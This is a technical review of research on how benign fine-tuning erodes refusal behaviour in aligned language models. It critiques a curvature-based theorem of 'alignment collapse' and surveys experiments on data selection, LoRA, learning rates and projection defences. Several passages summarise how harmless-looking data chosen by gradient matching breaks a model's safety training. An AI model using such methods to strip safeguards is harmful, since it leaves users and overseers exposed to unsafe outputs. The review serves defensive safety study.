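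The corollary in the main text gives the rate as $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, which counts the sensitivity twice. Multiplying the protected loss by four multiplies $F$ and $\lambda$ by four and doubles $\gamma$, which contains $F^{1/2}$. The damage should then be four times as large, which matches $\gamma^2t^4$, but $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$ becomes 16 times as large. The factor $\lambda$ would belong there if $\gamma$ measured the plain length of $\Pi H_Lg_L$. The proof in the appendix ends with $\gamma^2t^4$, so the extra $\lambda$ looks like a slip in the corollary's statement.

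### When the drift bound starts to apply

Early in training, the small initial overlap can outweigh the acceleration. In the main text's version of the drift bound, the middle term is $\varepsilon t$, so the right-hand side is negative until $t$ exceeds about $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. The appendix multiplies this term by $\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, which changes the threshold to $2\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\varepsilon/\gamma$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\lambda_1=100$, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 2.

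Before that time, safety may decline faster than $t^4$, because the initial overlap causes damage of order $t^2$. Safety may also recover briefly if the initial velocity and the acceleration point in opposite directions inside the sensitive subspace, because the weights' displacement there first grows, then returns to zero and changes sign. The corollary's claim that its lower bound holds for every $t$ from zero up to some $t_0$ therefore cannot be right unless $\varepsilon$ is zero.

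The drift bound also has an upper time limit, because the term $C't^3$ eventually overtakes $\gamma t^2/2$. The bound is positive for some stretch of time only if $\gamma^2>16\,C'\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\varepsilon$. Springer and colleagues do not estimate these constants for any model, so it is unknown whether such a stretch exists in a real fine-tuning run, or how many steps it would last.

### The gap left by the cubic remainder

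The conversion from drift to damage has a more serious problem. Its error term depends on the *whole* displacement, most of which lies outside the sensitive subspace and grows in proportion to $t$. The error can therefore be as large as some constant $K$ times $t^3$, and the lower bound becomes

$$P(\theta(t))\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}-K\,t^3 .$$

For small $t$, the cubic term on the right-hand side outweighs the quartic term, so the right-hand side is negative until $t$ exceeds $8K/\gamma^2$. The theorem applies only to sufficiently small $t$, yet the published proof goes straight from this expression to a bound proportional to $\gamma^2t^4$, which doesn't follow.

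Much of the result survives a more careful calculation. Suppose the protected behaviour is a list of outputs $z(\theta)$ and the protected loss is $\tfrac12\|z(\theta)-z(\theta_0)\|^2$. (For small changes in a language model's outputs, the KL divergence has this form after rescaling.) Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $z$ at the start, so that $F=J^\top J$, and suppose the initial overlap is exactly zero, meaning $Jg_L=0$. Expanding the outputs to second order along the training path gives

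$$P(\theta(t))\approx\frac{t^4}{8}\,\big\|\,J H_Lg_L+D^2z[g_L,g_L]\,\big\|^2 .$$

The cubic term has disappeared, so we should expect growth of order $t^4$, but the coefficient has two parts. The first, $JH_Lg_L$, is the bending of the training path, and $\gamma$ bounds the length of this vector from below. The second, $D^2z[g_L,g_L]$, is the second derivative of the protected outputs along the direction of training. It reflects how the sensitive directions turn, and it can add to the damage or cancel it.

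A case where they cancel shows that the corollary is false as stated. This happens in the two-weight example if training is unprojected, as in case (a), but the protected output is $y-0.05x^2$. All three assumptions hold, with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\gamma=1$, so by the corollary the protected loss should be about $t^4/8$, which is 2 at $t=2$. But $x$ grows as $t$ and $y$ as $0.05t^2$, so the weights follow almost exactly the curve on which the output is zero. The protected loss grows as $t^8$ and is only about 0.0002 at $t=2$.

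Exact cancellation like this would be a strange coincidence in a large network, but partial cancellation may not be, and a large $\gamma$ alone doesn't rule it out.

An appendix does consider turning. It assumes that $F$ changes by at most $L_F$ per unit of distance, and uses a standard result, the Davis–Kahan theorem, to limit how far the sensitive subspace can rotate:

$$\|\Pi(\theta)-\Pi(\theta_0)\|\le\frac{2L_F}{\Lambda}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\| ,$$

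where $\Lambda=\lambda_d-\lambda_{d+1}$ is the gap between the smallest sensitive eigenvalue and the next one down. Rotation in proportion to $t$, acting on a displacement in proportion to $t$, changes the drift by up to $\rho t^2$ for some constant $\rho$.

Although Springer and colleagues describe the effect of rotation as constant-factor and lower-order corrections, the rotation term $\rho t^2$ is of the same order as the drift and can remove the whole lower bound. Their appendix therefore requires $\gamma>\rho$, but the algebra needs $\gamma>2\rho$, and the main text states neither condition.

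### What happens under a projection

The theorem concerns training that starts orthogonal to the sensitive subspace and then proceeds without any constraint. A frozen projection works differently, because it removes the component along the original sensitive directions at *every* step:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-(I-\Pi)\,g_L(\theta(t)).$$

Multiplying both sides by $\Pi$ gives zero, so $\Pi(\theta(t)-\theta_0)=0$ for the whole run. The quantity that the drift theorem bounds from below stays at zero, however large $\gamma$ is. Curvature would otherwise push the weights into the original subspace, but the projection removes that push each time.

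Springer and colleagues nevertheless write that projection gives only temporary protection, because curvature bends the path back into sensitive regions. That can still be true if "sensitive regions" means the ones at the *current* weights. The argument then rests on rotation, and the relevant formula is

$$P(\theta(t))\approx\frac{t^4}{8}\,\big\|D^2z[\tilde g,\tilde g]\big\|^2,\qquad \tilde g=(I-\Pi)\,g_L ,$$

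assuming that the projection covers every direction in which $F$ is non-zero. Growth is still quartic, as in case (b) of the two-weight example, but the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss has dropped out. Measuring $\gamma$ would therefore reveal very little about how long a frozen projection lasts. For that, one needs to know how quickly the protected outputs curve along the projected direction.

If the projection covers only the top $d$ directions, the eigenvalues below the cut-off also contribute to the damage. They sum to at most $\varepsilon$, so they add at most about $\tfrac12\varepsilon\|g_L\|^2t^2$. This contribution grows only as $t^2$, so it can be the larger of the two early on.

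GuardSpace is an awkward choice for the paper's example of a defence that curvature defeats. With an exact null space, its guarantee would hold however far the weights moved, so curvature could not defeat it. GuardSpace's real weaknesses are that its null space is approximate and that it protects only a limited set of inputs, and the Alignment Instability Condition describes neither.

A refreshed projection follows the sensitive subspace as it rotates. Springer and colleagues recommend tracking the subspace, so their advice handles the rotation better than their theorem does.

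### How much "inevitable" means

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as "structurally inevitable" once their condition holds. This would be a reasonable conditional claim if the proof were complete, but it does not mean that fine-tuning an aligned model must make it unsafe. The conclusion requires $\gamma$ to be large enough, and it holds only for a short initial period whose length depends on the smoothness of the losses.

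Some coupling is almost guaranteed, since a vector in a space of billions of dimensions will rarely be *exactly* orthogonal to a given subspace, but the coupling must also be large enough to matter. If $H_Lg_L$ pointed in a random direction, only $d/n$ of its squared length would fall in the sensitive subspace, and the drift would be as negligible as the random update was. The theorem requires the acceleration to favour sensitive directions far more than chance would, but its assumptions don't explain why it should.

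Curvature could plausibly carry fine-tuning into safety-sensitive directions because multiplying by $H_L$ amplifies the directions in which the fine-tuning loss is sharp, and the two losses belong to the same network. For example, if changes to the final layers strongly affect every kind of output, both losses may be sharp in many of the same directions. But this would usually give the *gradient* a large component in those directions too, since the gradient of a roughly quadratic loss is its Hessian times the displacement from its minimum. Initial orthogonality would then fail, and the damage would initially grow as $t^2$.

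The fourth-power law also fits the speed of real failures less well than Springer and colleagues suggest. They cite experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps, and say the law explains such rapid collapse, but damage that grows as $t^4$ starts slowly. A quarter of the way through a run, it has reached 1/256 of its final size, compared with 1/16 for damage that grows as $t^2$. Quartic growth could still produce a sharp drop in refusals if the model switches from refusing to complying when the damage crosses some threshold, but so could quadratic growth.

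A June 2026 abstract makes a milder claim about the same theorem, one much closer to what the mathematics supports. It offers "sufficient conditions under which static first-order protection can fail", and the claim is now that curvature "can" cause drift into sensitive directions. The abstract appears under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, including Springer, 2026), although that title describes adversarial attacks and the abstract doesn't.

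### What the experiments tested

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tested whether the Fisher matrix is low-rank and whether a score based on it is related to harmfulness after fine-tuning. They did not measure $\gamma$, check initial orthogonality, or plot the loss of safety against training time to see whether it follows $t^4$.

To estimate the Fisher matrix, Springer and colleagues computed gradients for 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset for safety training. They treated every weight matrix separately and compressed each of its gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The eigenvalues fell off steeply in all the modules they examined. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, however many directions matter for safety, so only the steep fall within those 100 is informative.

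The paper also proves that low-rank structure in a layer's activations implies a low-rank Fisher matrix, but in a weaker sense. If the relevant signals span $r$ dimensions in a layer of width 4,096, the Fisher matrix has rank at most $4{,}096\,r$. For $r=10$, that allows about 41,000 directions, which is small only relative to the total of 16.8 million.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* compares safety with ordinary knowledge. It computes Fisher eigenvalues from 100 safety examples and 100 science questions, keeping the top 64 for each module. The largest eigenvalue makes up 49% of the total for safety and 27% for science, and the estimated rank is 8 for safety and 11 for science. Sensitivity is more concentrated for safety, but it is evidently low-rank for science too, so the low-rank assumption can't explain on its own why safety would be more fragile than knowledge.

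In the same experiments, after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the Fisher matrix's largest eigenvalue in one of the last layer's modules had grown 11.2-fold for safety and about 1.2-fold for science. In the middle layers, the safety eigenvalues shrank. A constant $F$ is therefore a poor approximation even over a short run.

However, these estimates use the gradients of fixed refusals, and these gradients grow as the model becomes less likely to refuse. Some of the 11-fold increase may therefore be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause.

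The other test used an *overlap score*, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the compressed change in the weights after fine-tuning. This is twice the protected loss that the quadratic approximation predicts. The score depends only on where the weights ended up, so it cannot show whether the gradient overlapped with the sensitive subspace from the first step or turned toward it later. Random compression to 4,096 numbers also adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1.6%, to the cosine between two vectors. The random-direction argument concerns overlaps of around 0.02%, which are far too small to detect with that much error.

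Springer and colleagues say that the curvature calculation is still too expensive, although they also propose that practitioners estimate $\gamma$ before training. The full Hessian is certainly out of reach for a model with billions of weights. But $\gamma$ needs only the product $H_Lg_L$, which standard software can compute for a few times the cost of a gradient. Given safety gradients $s_1,\dots,s_N$ and the corresponding estimate of $F$,

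$$(H_Lg_L)^\top F\,(H_Lg_L)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_i^\top H_Lg_L\big)^2 ,$$

so 100 safety examples would require 100 inner products. This gives $\gamma^2$ plus a small contribution from outside the sensitive subspace. Repeating the calculation with random vectors of the same length as $H_Lg_L$ would show whether the coupling is any stronger than chance.

### Other explanations for the same failures

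Initial orthogonality may be the least likely of the three assumptions to hold. Ponkshe and colleagues found that prompts with different implications for safety activate overlapping representations, and describe safety as highly entangled with a model's general learning. If so, much useful fine-tuning would overlap with safety from the start and do damage of order $t^2$ even without curvature. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on unintended changes that also depends on first-order overlap.

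*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* also supports a role for curvature, though a different one from the theorem's. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia-70M, and then resumed training on its original pre-training data, which tends to erase what fine-tuning taught. They split each step's change in the fine-tuning loss into first-order and second-order terms. The second-order term mattered more when the fine-tuning mix had contained less pre-training data. The researchers conclude that curvature can erase a behaviour even when the gradients of the fine-tuning and pre-training losses don't conflict.

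Their second-order term measures the curvature of the *protected* loss, which here is the loss on the fine-tuning data, over one finite step. This term contributes nothing in gradient flow, because the steps are infinitely small. The drift that Springer and colleagues describe would appear in the first-order term. As the weights move into sensitive directions, the protected gradient becomes nonzero and begins to conflict with the training gradient. All of the damage in case (a) of the two-weight example arises this way. The Pythia result therefore supports the general idea that curvature causes forgetting, but it doesn't test the acceleration theorem.

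*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes instead that later fine-tuning pulls a model back along a persistent direction set early in training. Under the acceleration theorem, the drift follows $\Pi H_Lg_L$, which depends on the fine-tuning task. Comparing the directions in which several unrelated tasks weaken the same model's refusals could therefore help distinguish the two explanations. If the directions were nearly the same and stayed the same during training, a frozen projection should protect refusals for much longer than Springer and colleagues expect.

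## What measurements of benign fine-tuning show

Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature coupling in their theorem, so the evidence for it is indirect. The damage could instead come from a fine-tuning gradient that conflicts with safety from the first step, or from steps that are too large. If initial conflict is the cause, choosing different training examples should prevent most of the damage. If curvature bends the training path, examples with no initial conflict should still damage safety, and following the same path in smaller steps shouldn't help. If large steps are the cause, a lower learning rate should preserve refusals even when training runs longer to compensate.

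### Seven datasets and two small models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, six of which had only 100 examples. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average scores.

| Training data | Qwen3, full | Llama 3.2, full | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama 3.2, LoRA |
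|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca instructions, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca instructions, selected | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

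Full fine-tuning on maths raised Qwen3's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. Qwen3's learning rate was twice Llama's, so the larger increase doesn't establish that Qwen3 is more fragile.

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the LoRA runs scored 1.10, against 1.11 for the original Llama model. Because the answers were random samples, a difference of 0.01 is too small to show a change in either direction, so these two runs probably did not measurably increase harmfulness.

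The selected Alpaca instructions look as harmless as the random ones, but other researchers had picked them, by matching gradients, to break the safety of an older Llama model. Full fine-tuning on the selected instructions raised Llama 3.2's score to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random instructions, as the conflict explanation predicts.

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score (the final parameter change weighted by the safety Fisher matrix) was clearly higher for bad advice and explicitly harmful answers than for the ordinary datasets. The selected Alpaca instructions did about as much damage as the bad advice, but the score did not clearly separate them from the ordinary datasets. It worked best on datasets that a person could have flagged by reading them. Springer and colleagues attribute the weak separation to noise from compressing the weights, or to the variety of the Alpaca data.

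With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, making a Fisher matrix from the original model less relevant. They also suggest that LoRA strengthens the curvature coupling, but they did not measure this.

The full fine-tuning results may also have a simpler explanation. The score grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so some datasets may score higher just because they move the weights further. Dividing the score by the squared distance would show whether direction also matters.

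### Training on examples with little gradient conflict

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues tested whether conflict is necessary. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each as released and after extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples. The extra training reduced the attack success rate on HEx-PHI to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples then raised it to between 59.6% and 85.7%. At their batch size, five passes through 100 examples take only 25 updates.

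They ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled a gradient from harmful data, and trained Llama on the 100 with the lowest similarity. The attack success rate was still high:

| Llama 3.1 model | 100 low-conflict examples | 100 random examples |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 52.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 safety examples | 54.2% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 54.6% | 63.4% |

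Training on low-conflict examples prevented between 14% and 35% of the damage, measured from each model's starting point. A second ranking method reduced the damage for two of the models, but for the third, low-conflict examples were worse than random ones (70.6% versus 63.4%). Guo and colleagues say that high-conflict examples damaged safety comparably, but they give figures only for low-conflict and random examples.

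This doesn't necessarily conflict with the large effect of selection on Llama 3.2. In this experiment, random examples already brought the attack success rate to between 63% and 83%, which left little room for more damaging ones to raise it much further. Random examples did much less damage to Llama 3.2.

Low initial conflict doesn't keep a model safe. This fits Springer and colleagues' view, since the ranking uses gradients from the start of training and conflict could develop during the 25 updates, but it fits the step-size explanation equally well. The ranking is also only a proxy for conflict, because a gradient that doesn't resemble those from harmful training may still conflict with the loss on refusals.

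### Does alignment make safety sharp or flat?

Both teams find that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity of refusals, but they disagree about how sharp those directions are. Springer and colleagues describe alignment as sitting in sharply curved subspaces, whereas Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training cut the largest eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. This may be partly because Springer and colleagues measured ordinary chat models without the extra training.

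If the matrix is 100 times smaller, the same small movement of the weights should do 100 times less damage. In practice, the extra training on 10,000 examples helped only a little. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's attack success rate was 59.6% with the extra training and 75.4% without it. Qwen's was slightly higher with the extra training (67.5%) than without it (63.6%).

The flattening may largely reflect the model's confidence. Suppose the model chooses between refusing and complying, and refuses with probability $p$. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the model's preference for refusing (the difference between the two raw scores) is $1-p$, so the Fisher estimate, which uses fixed refusals, scales as

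$$(1-p)^2 .$$

Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces this from 0.01 to 0.0001, a 100-fold flattening, even if the weights control the preference as strongly as before. A moderate shift in the preference would still turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

By the same arithmetic, weaker refusals would produce some of the 11.2-fold rise in the last layer after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues see the rise as a sign that fine-tuning disrupts the "routing" from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. In their view, the geometry of the protected behaviour changes during training. Springer and colleagues treat this effect as a correction to their own theorem.

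### Refusals return after a few examples

Guo and colleagues looked for where the routing fails by examining the first word of the model's answer to harmful prompts. They estimated from each layer's internal state how strongly the model favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew sooner and ended higher.

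Guo and colleagues then used *activation patching*, which copies an internal state from one model into another while both process the same prompt. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. Copying it in the other direction made the safe model favour compliance. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

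The patching result can't support that conclusion. After the final layer, the model only normalises the state and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each word. Copying the final state is therefore almost the same as copying the scores, and it would restore nearly 100% of the preference even if all the damage were in the first layer. Swapping the weights of individual layers between the two models would be a better test.

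The recovery experiments are more convincing. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even without further training, starting the answer with "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. Such small interventions seem unlikely to have taught a model to recognise harmful requests from scratch, so that ability had probably survived.

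A model that refused every request would also have an attack success rate of zero. Tests of general knowledge may not reveal this, since multiple-choice scoring often just compares the probabilities of the possible answers. Counting refusals of harmless requests would show whether a model is refusing everything.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* provides some independent support. It compared models before and after fine-tuning and found correlations above 0.77 between their responses to harmful content, but low or negative correlations on task and general data.

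### LoRA and sharpness-aware training lose their effect

If sharpness near the output causes the failure, training methods that limit it should help. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and *adaptive sharpness-aware minimization* (ASAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so favours flat regions. The table gives the attack success rate after training on 100 and on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

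| Starting model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 75.4% → 71.2% | 2.4% → 44.8% | 63.3% → 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6% → 67.6% | 11.0% → 31.2% | 42.1% → 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 63.6% → 57.9% | 4.5% → 9.1% | 32.7% → 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5% → 57.6% | 2.5% → 16.7% | 24.5% → 34.2% |

LoRA preserved refusals well in the short runs but much less in the long ones, at least for Llama. A short LoRA run had only about 20 updates, while a long one had nearly 800. LoRA's two matrices usually start with a product of zero, so the first few updates barely change the model. Llama's MMLU score fell only from 68.6% to 68.2% with LoRA, whereas full fine-tuning cut it to 55.0%. LoRA may therefore have preserved refusals early on largely because the model had not yet changed much in any respect.

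ASAM targets sharpness more directly, but it protected Llama only modestly, even with 100 examples. Sharpness seems to contribute to the damage, though these results don't suggest that controlling sharpness is enough to prevent it.

LoRA's early protection also doesn't hold in every case. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 became slightly more harmful after LoRA training on 100 maths problems than after full fine-tuning. But the LoRA runs used three passes through the data and the full fine-tuning runs used one, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

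### Learning rate, batch size and number of passes

The strongest case for blaming step size comes from Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes, and how many batches of gradients they combined before each update. Better settings reduced the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62% while the model followed instructions about equally well. (These figures come from matching keywords, which counts any answer containing a standard refusal phrase as safe.)

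In one experiment, models were trained for longer at low learning rates so that they had a chance to learn as much as at higher rates. At a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, extra passes over the data reduced the attack success rate from 15.56% to 8.56%, while at $5\times10^{-5}$ it stayed high throughout. This result is hard to reconcile with the acceleration theorem. The drift that the theorem describes occurs even with infinitely small steps, so a lower learning rate with more steps should not prevent it.

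Kim and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights during training,

$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-m)\,\theta_t ,$$

and used the averaged model at the end. This lowered the attack success rate to 2.7% with no safety data. If the average starts at the original weights, they keep a share of $m^T$ after $T$ steps, which is 37% for $m=0.999$ and 1,000 steps. Averaging therefore smooths the path, but it also leaves the model closer to where it started, which should reduce interference whatever its cause.

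In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report an older experiment that helps separate the effect of step length from that of the amount of training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through Alpaca with different learning rates and batch sizes. Before training, 0.3% of its answers to harmful prompts were highly harmful. After training, the percentages were as follows.

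| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

In the theorem, training time $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. A batch of 128 needs an eighth as many steps as a batch of 16, so the last run in the bottom row, with 2.5 times the learning rate, had $2.5/8$, or 31%, of the training time of the first run in the top row. By the fourth-power law, it should have done about 1% as much damage. But 34.2% of its answers were highly harmful, compared with 23.6% for the first run.

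The law evidently doesn't describe whole runs, though this doesn't refute the theorem, which covers only the beginning of training. Larger batches also have less noise, so fewer of their steps cancel out, and the weights may move further than the training time suggests. Even so, the higher learning rate did roughly twice the damage at every batch size.

More passes over the data did not steadily increase harm. Qi and colleagues found that 16.1% of Llama 2's answers were highly harmful after one pass, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 31.8%, 27.3% and 23.0%. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with full fine-tuning, 1,250 updates did about as much damage as 25. Most of the harm happens early and then levels off, so distinguishing $t^4$ growth from $t^2$ would require measuring harm after each of the first couple of dozen updates.

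Guo and colleagues used settings close to the most harmful ones for safety. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above $5\times10^{-5}$ and peaked with batches of 10 to 20 and with 50 to 100 selected examples. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a batch of 20 and 100 examples. Their full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples also reduced Llama's MMLU score to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. That run destroyed most of the model's general knowledge, so it is a poor guide to how careful fine-tuning affects refusals.

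Lower learning rates don't solve the problem, though. *DataRx* (2026) reports that Mistral, the least safe of its models before fine-tuning, lost a good deal of safety even at $2\times10^{-5}$. Higher rates also generally gave better accuracy on the new task, so a model trained at a lower rate may learn less. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* therefore proposes fixing a capability goal first and comparing safety among models trained to reach it. Kim and colleagues' results are still fairly good by that standard, because their models kept similar instruction-following scores. But those scores come from a general conversation test, which is a weaker check than a specific task the model had to learn.

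The choice of data also matters. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from another instruction dataset, ORCA, the attack success rate was zero, and with 50,000 it was 0.19%. Training on Alpaca gave a rate of 18.46%. They found that ORCA resembled safety data slightly more than the other datasets did, but they doubt that such a weak resemblance explains the result.

### Following the weights during training

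In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a whole training run, which comes closer to testing the theorem. They first fine-tuned copies of a model on harmful data and used the resulting weight changes as "danger" directions. Moving the original model along these directions made it steadily less safe. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples with LoRA and measured how far the weights had moved along each danger direction at every step.

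The weights moved quickly at first, from 0 to about 6 units along the danger directions, while a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the original model sits in a basin where moderate drift does little harm, and that safety collapses once the weights leave it.

The theorem instead predicts that movement in sensitive directions starts slowly and speeds up as $t^2$. Fast early movement suggests that the gradient had a component along the danger directions from the start. However, these directions need not lie in the sensitive subspace of the Fisher matrix, and a decreasing learning rate could explain the later slowdown. The delayed collapse also shows how weights drifting at a steady rate can cause a sudden loss of safety.

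The Pythia-70M experiment in *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* separated conflict from curvature at each step of resumed pre-training. If $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and $g_R$ is the gradient of the resumed training, one step of plain gradient descent changes the fine-tuning loss by about

$$-\eta\,g^\top g_R+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_R^\top H\,g_R .$$

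The first term measures conflict between the gradients, and the second measures curvature. Narrower fine-tuning data came with higher curvature specifically along the direction of the new updates. This direction matters because curvature can do damage only where training moves along it.

The ratio of the curvature term to the conflict term is proportional to $\eta$, so covering the same distance with half the learning rate and twice as many steps would leave the total from conflict about the same but halve the total from curvature. Curvature of this kind could therefore explain why Kim and colleagues' lower learning rates helped. Conflict could also explain it if the lower rates left the weights closer to their starting point. A 70-million-parameter model has no refusals worth measuring, so finding out which term dominates in an aligned chat model would require repeating the decomposition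 on one.

### Blocking a single direction

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas tested their idea that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its early training. They used the model's training history to define a *reversion direction* for its internal representations. After one update on harmless data, the change in the representations had a cosine of 0.43 with this direction. The cosine was 0.65 at both step 20 and step 100.

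All of these values were above the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is easy to exceed; in a space of 4,096 dimensions, for instance, a cosine of 0.04 would be enough. Changes in a network's representations also tend to share a few dominant directions, so a comparison with fine-tuning on other tasks would be more informative. Still, a cosine of 0.43 after a single update is hard to reconcile with the idea that training begins at right angles to whatever matters for safety, unless the reversion direction in the representations corresponds to something quite different in the weights.

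Blocking movement along the reversion direction throughout training reduced harmfulness after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of task performance. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the drift changes the outcome. It also suggests that some defences of this kind may work despite the overlap between safe and useful directions that Ponkshe and colleagues warn about. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that theirs is the only direction that matters for safety. The final cosine was −0.21, so the intervention left the representations displaced in the opposite direction, yet some harmfulness remained. Blocking the direction prevented 55% of the increase in harmfulness if the level before fine-tuning was zero, or 75% if it was already 5%.

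## Interference that first-order theory itself predicts

Poppi and Lukas saw movement along their reversion direction after a single update. Damage can start this early without curvature. If the fine-tuning gradient overlaps with the gradients of the protected outputs, the first-order term of the Taylor expansion predicts a change, so the protected behaviour can get worse even when the linear approximation is perfectly accurate.

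This interference is easy to confuse with the failure of a frozen projection, but the two are different. A frozen projection starts with a valid first-order guarantee that stops holding as the weights move. Plain fine-tuning usually has no such guarantee to begin with, and keeping it in the linear regime doesn't provide one.

Even an exactly linear model can forget. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies linear models that learn several tasks in turn, where some setting of the weights would solve them all. Gradient descent moves to the nearest weights that fit the new task, which may not fit the old one. With two tasks, forgetting is worst when the angles between their input spaces are intermediate, and there is none if every angle is 0 or 90 degrees. This is because tasks at 90 degrees use separate directions,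 while at 0 degrees a model that has learned the first task already fits the second, so its weights don't change. Interference therefore depends on both the overlap between tasks and the size of the change the new data require.

### From an edit to a minimum change elsewhere

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (2026), Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. They measure interference by *spillover*, which is half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other population of inputs. The definitions are simplest for a model $f$ with one output.

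The *fine-tuning tangent space* is the span of the output gradients $\nabla f(x_i)$ at the starting weights, one for each of the $m$ fine-tuning inputs. In a linear model with squared-error loss, the training gradient is always a weighted sum of these output gradients, so gradient descent changes the weights only along directions in this space.

The *population tangent kernel* is the matrix

$$K=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\big],$$

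averaged over the protected inputs. A weight movement $v$ changes the protected outputs by $v^\top Kv$ in mean square, to first order, so $K$ does the job that the Fisher matrix did for refusals. (It is not the neural tangent kernel, which compares pairs of inputs.)

The *tangent-space overlap* $\gamma$ comes from the least disruptive direction in the tangent space:

$$\gamma^2=\min_{v}\;\frac{v^\top Kv}{\|v\|^2}\quad\text{over non-zero } v \text{ in the tangent space.}$$

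Now let $e$ be the list of output changes that the edit requires, and let $J$ have the fine-tuning gradients as its rows. Fitting the edit means $J\Delta=e$. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $J$, then $\|e\|\le\sigma_{\max}\|\Delta\|$, so the weights must move at least $\|e\|/\sigma_{\max}$. Because $\Delta$ lies in the tangent space, that movement has a minimum effect elsewhere:

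$$\text{spillover}=\tfrac12\Delta^\top K\Delta\;\ge\;\tfrac12\gamma^2\|\Delta\|^2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma\|e\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2 .$$

The published derivation loses the factor ½ partway through, which makes its linear bound twice as large as it should be.

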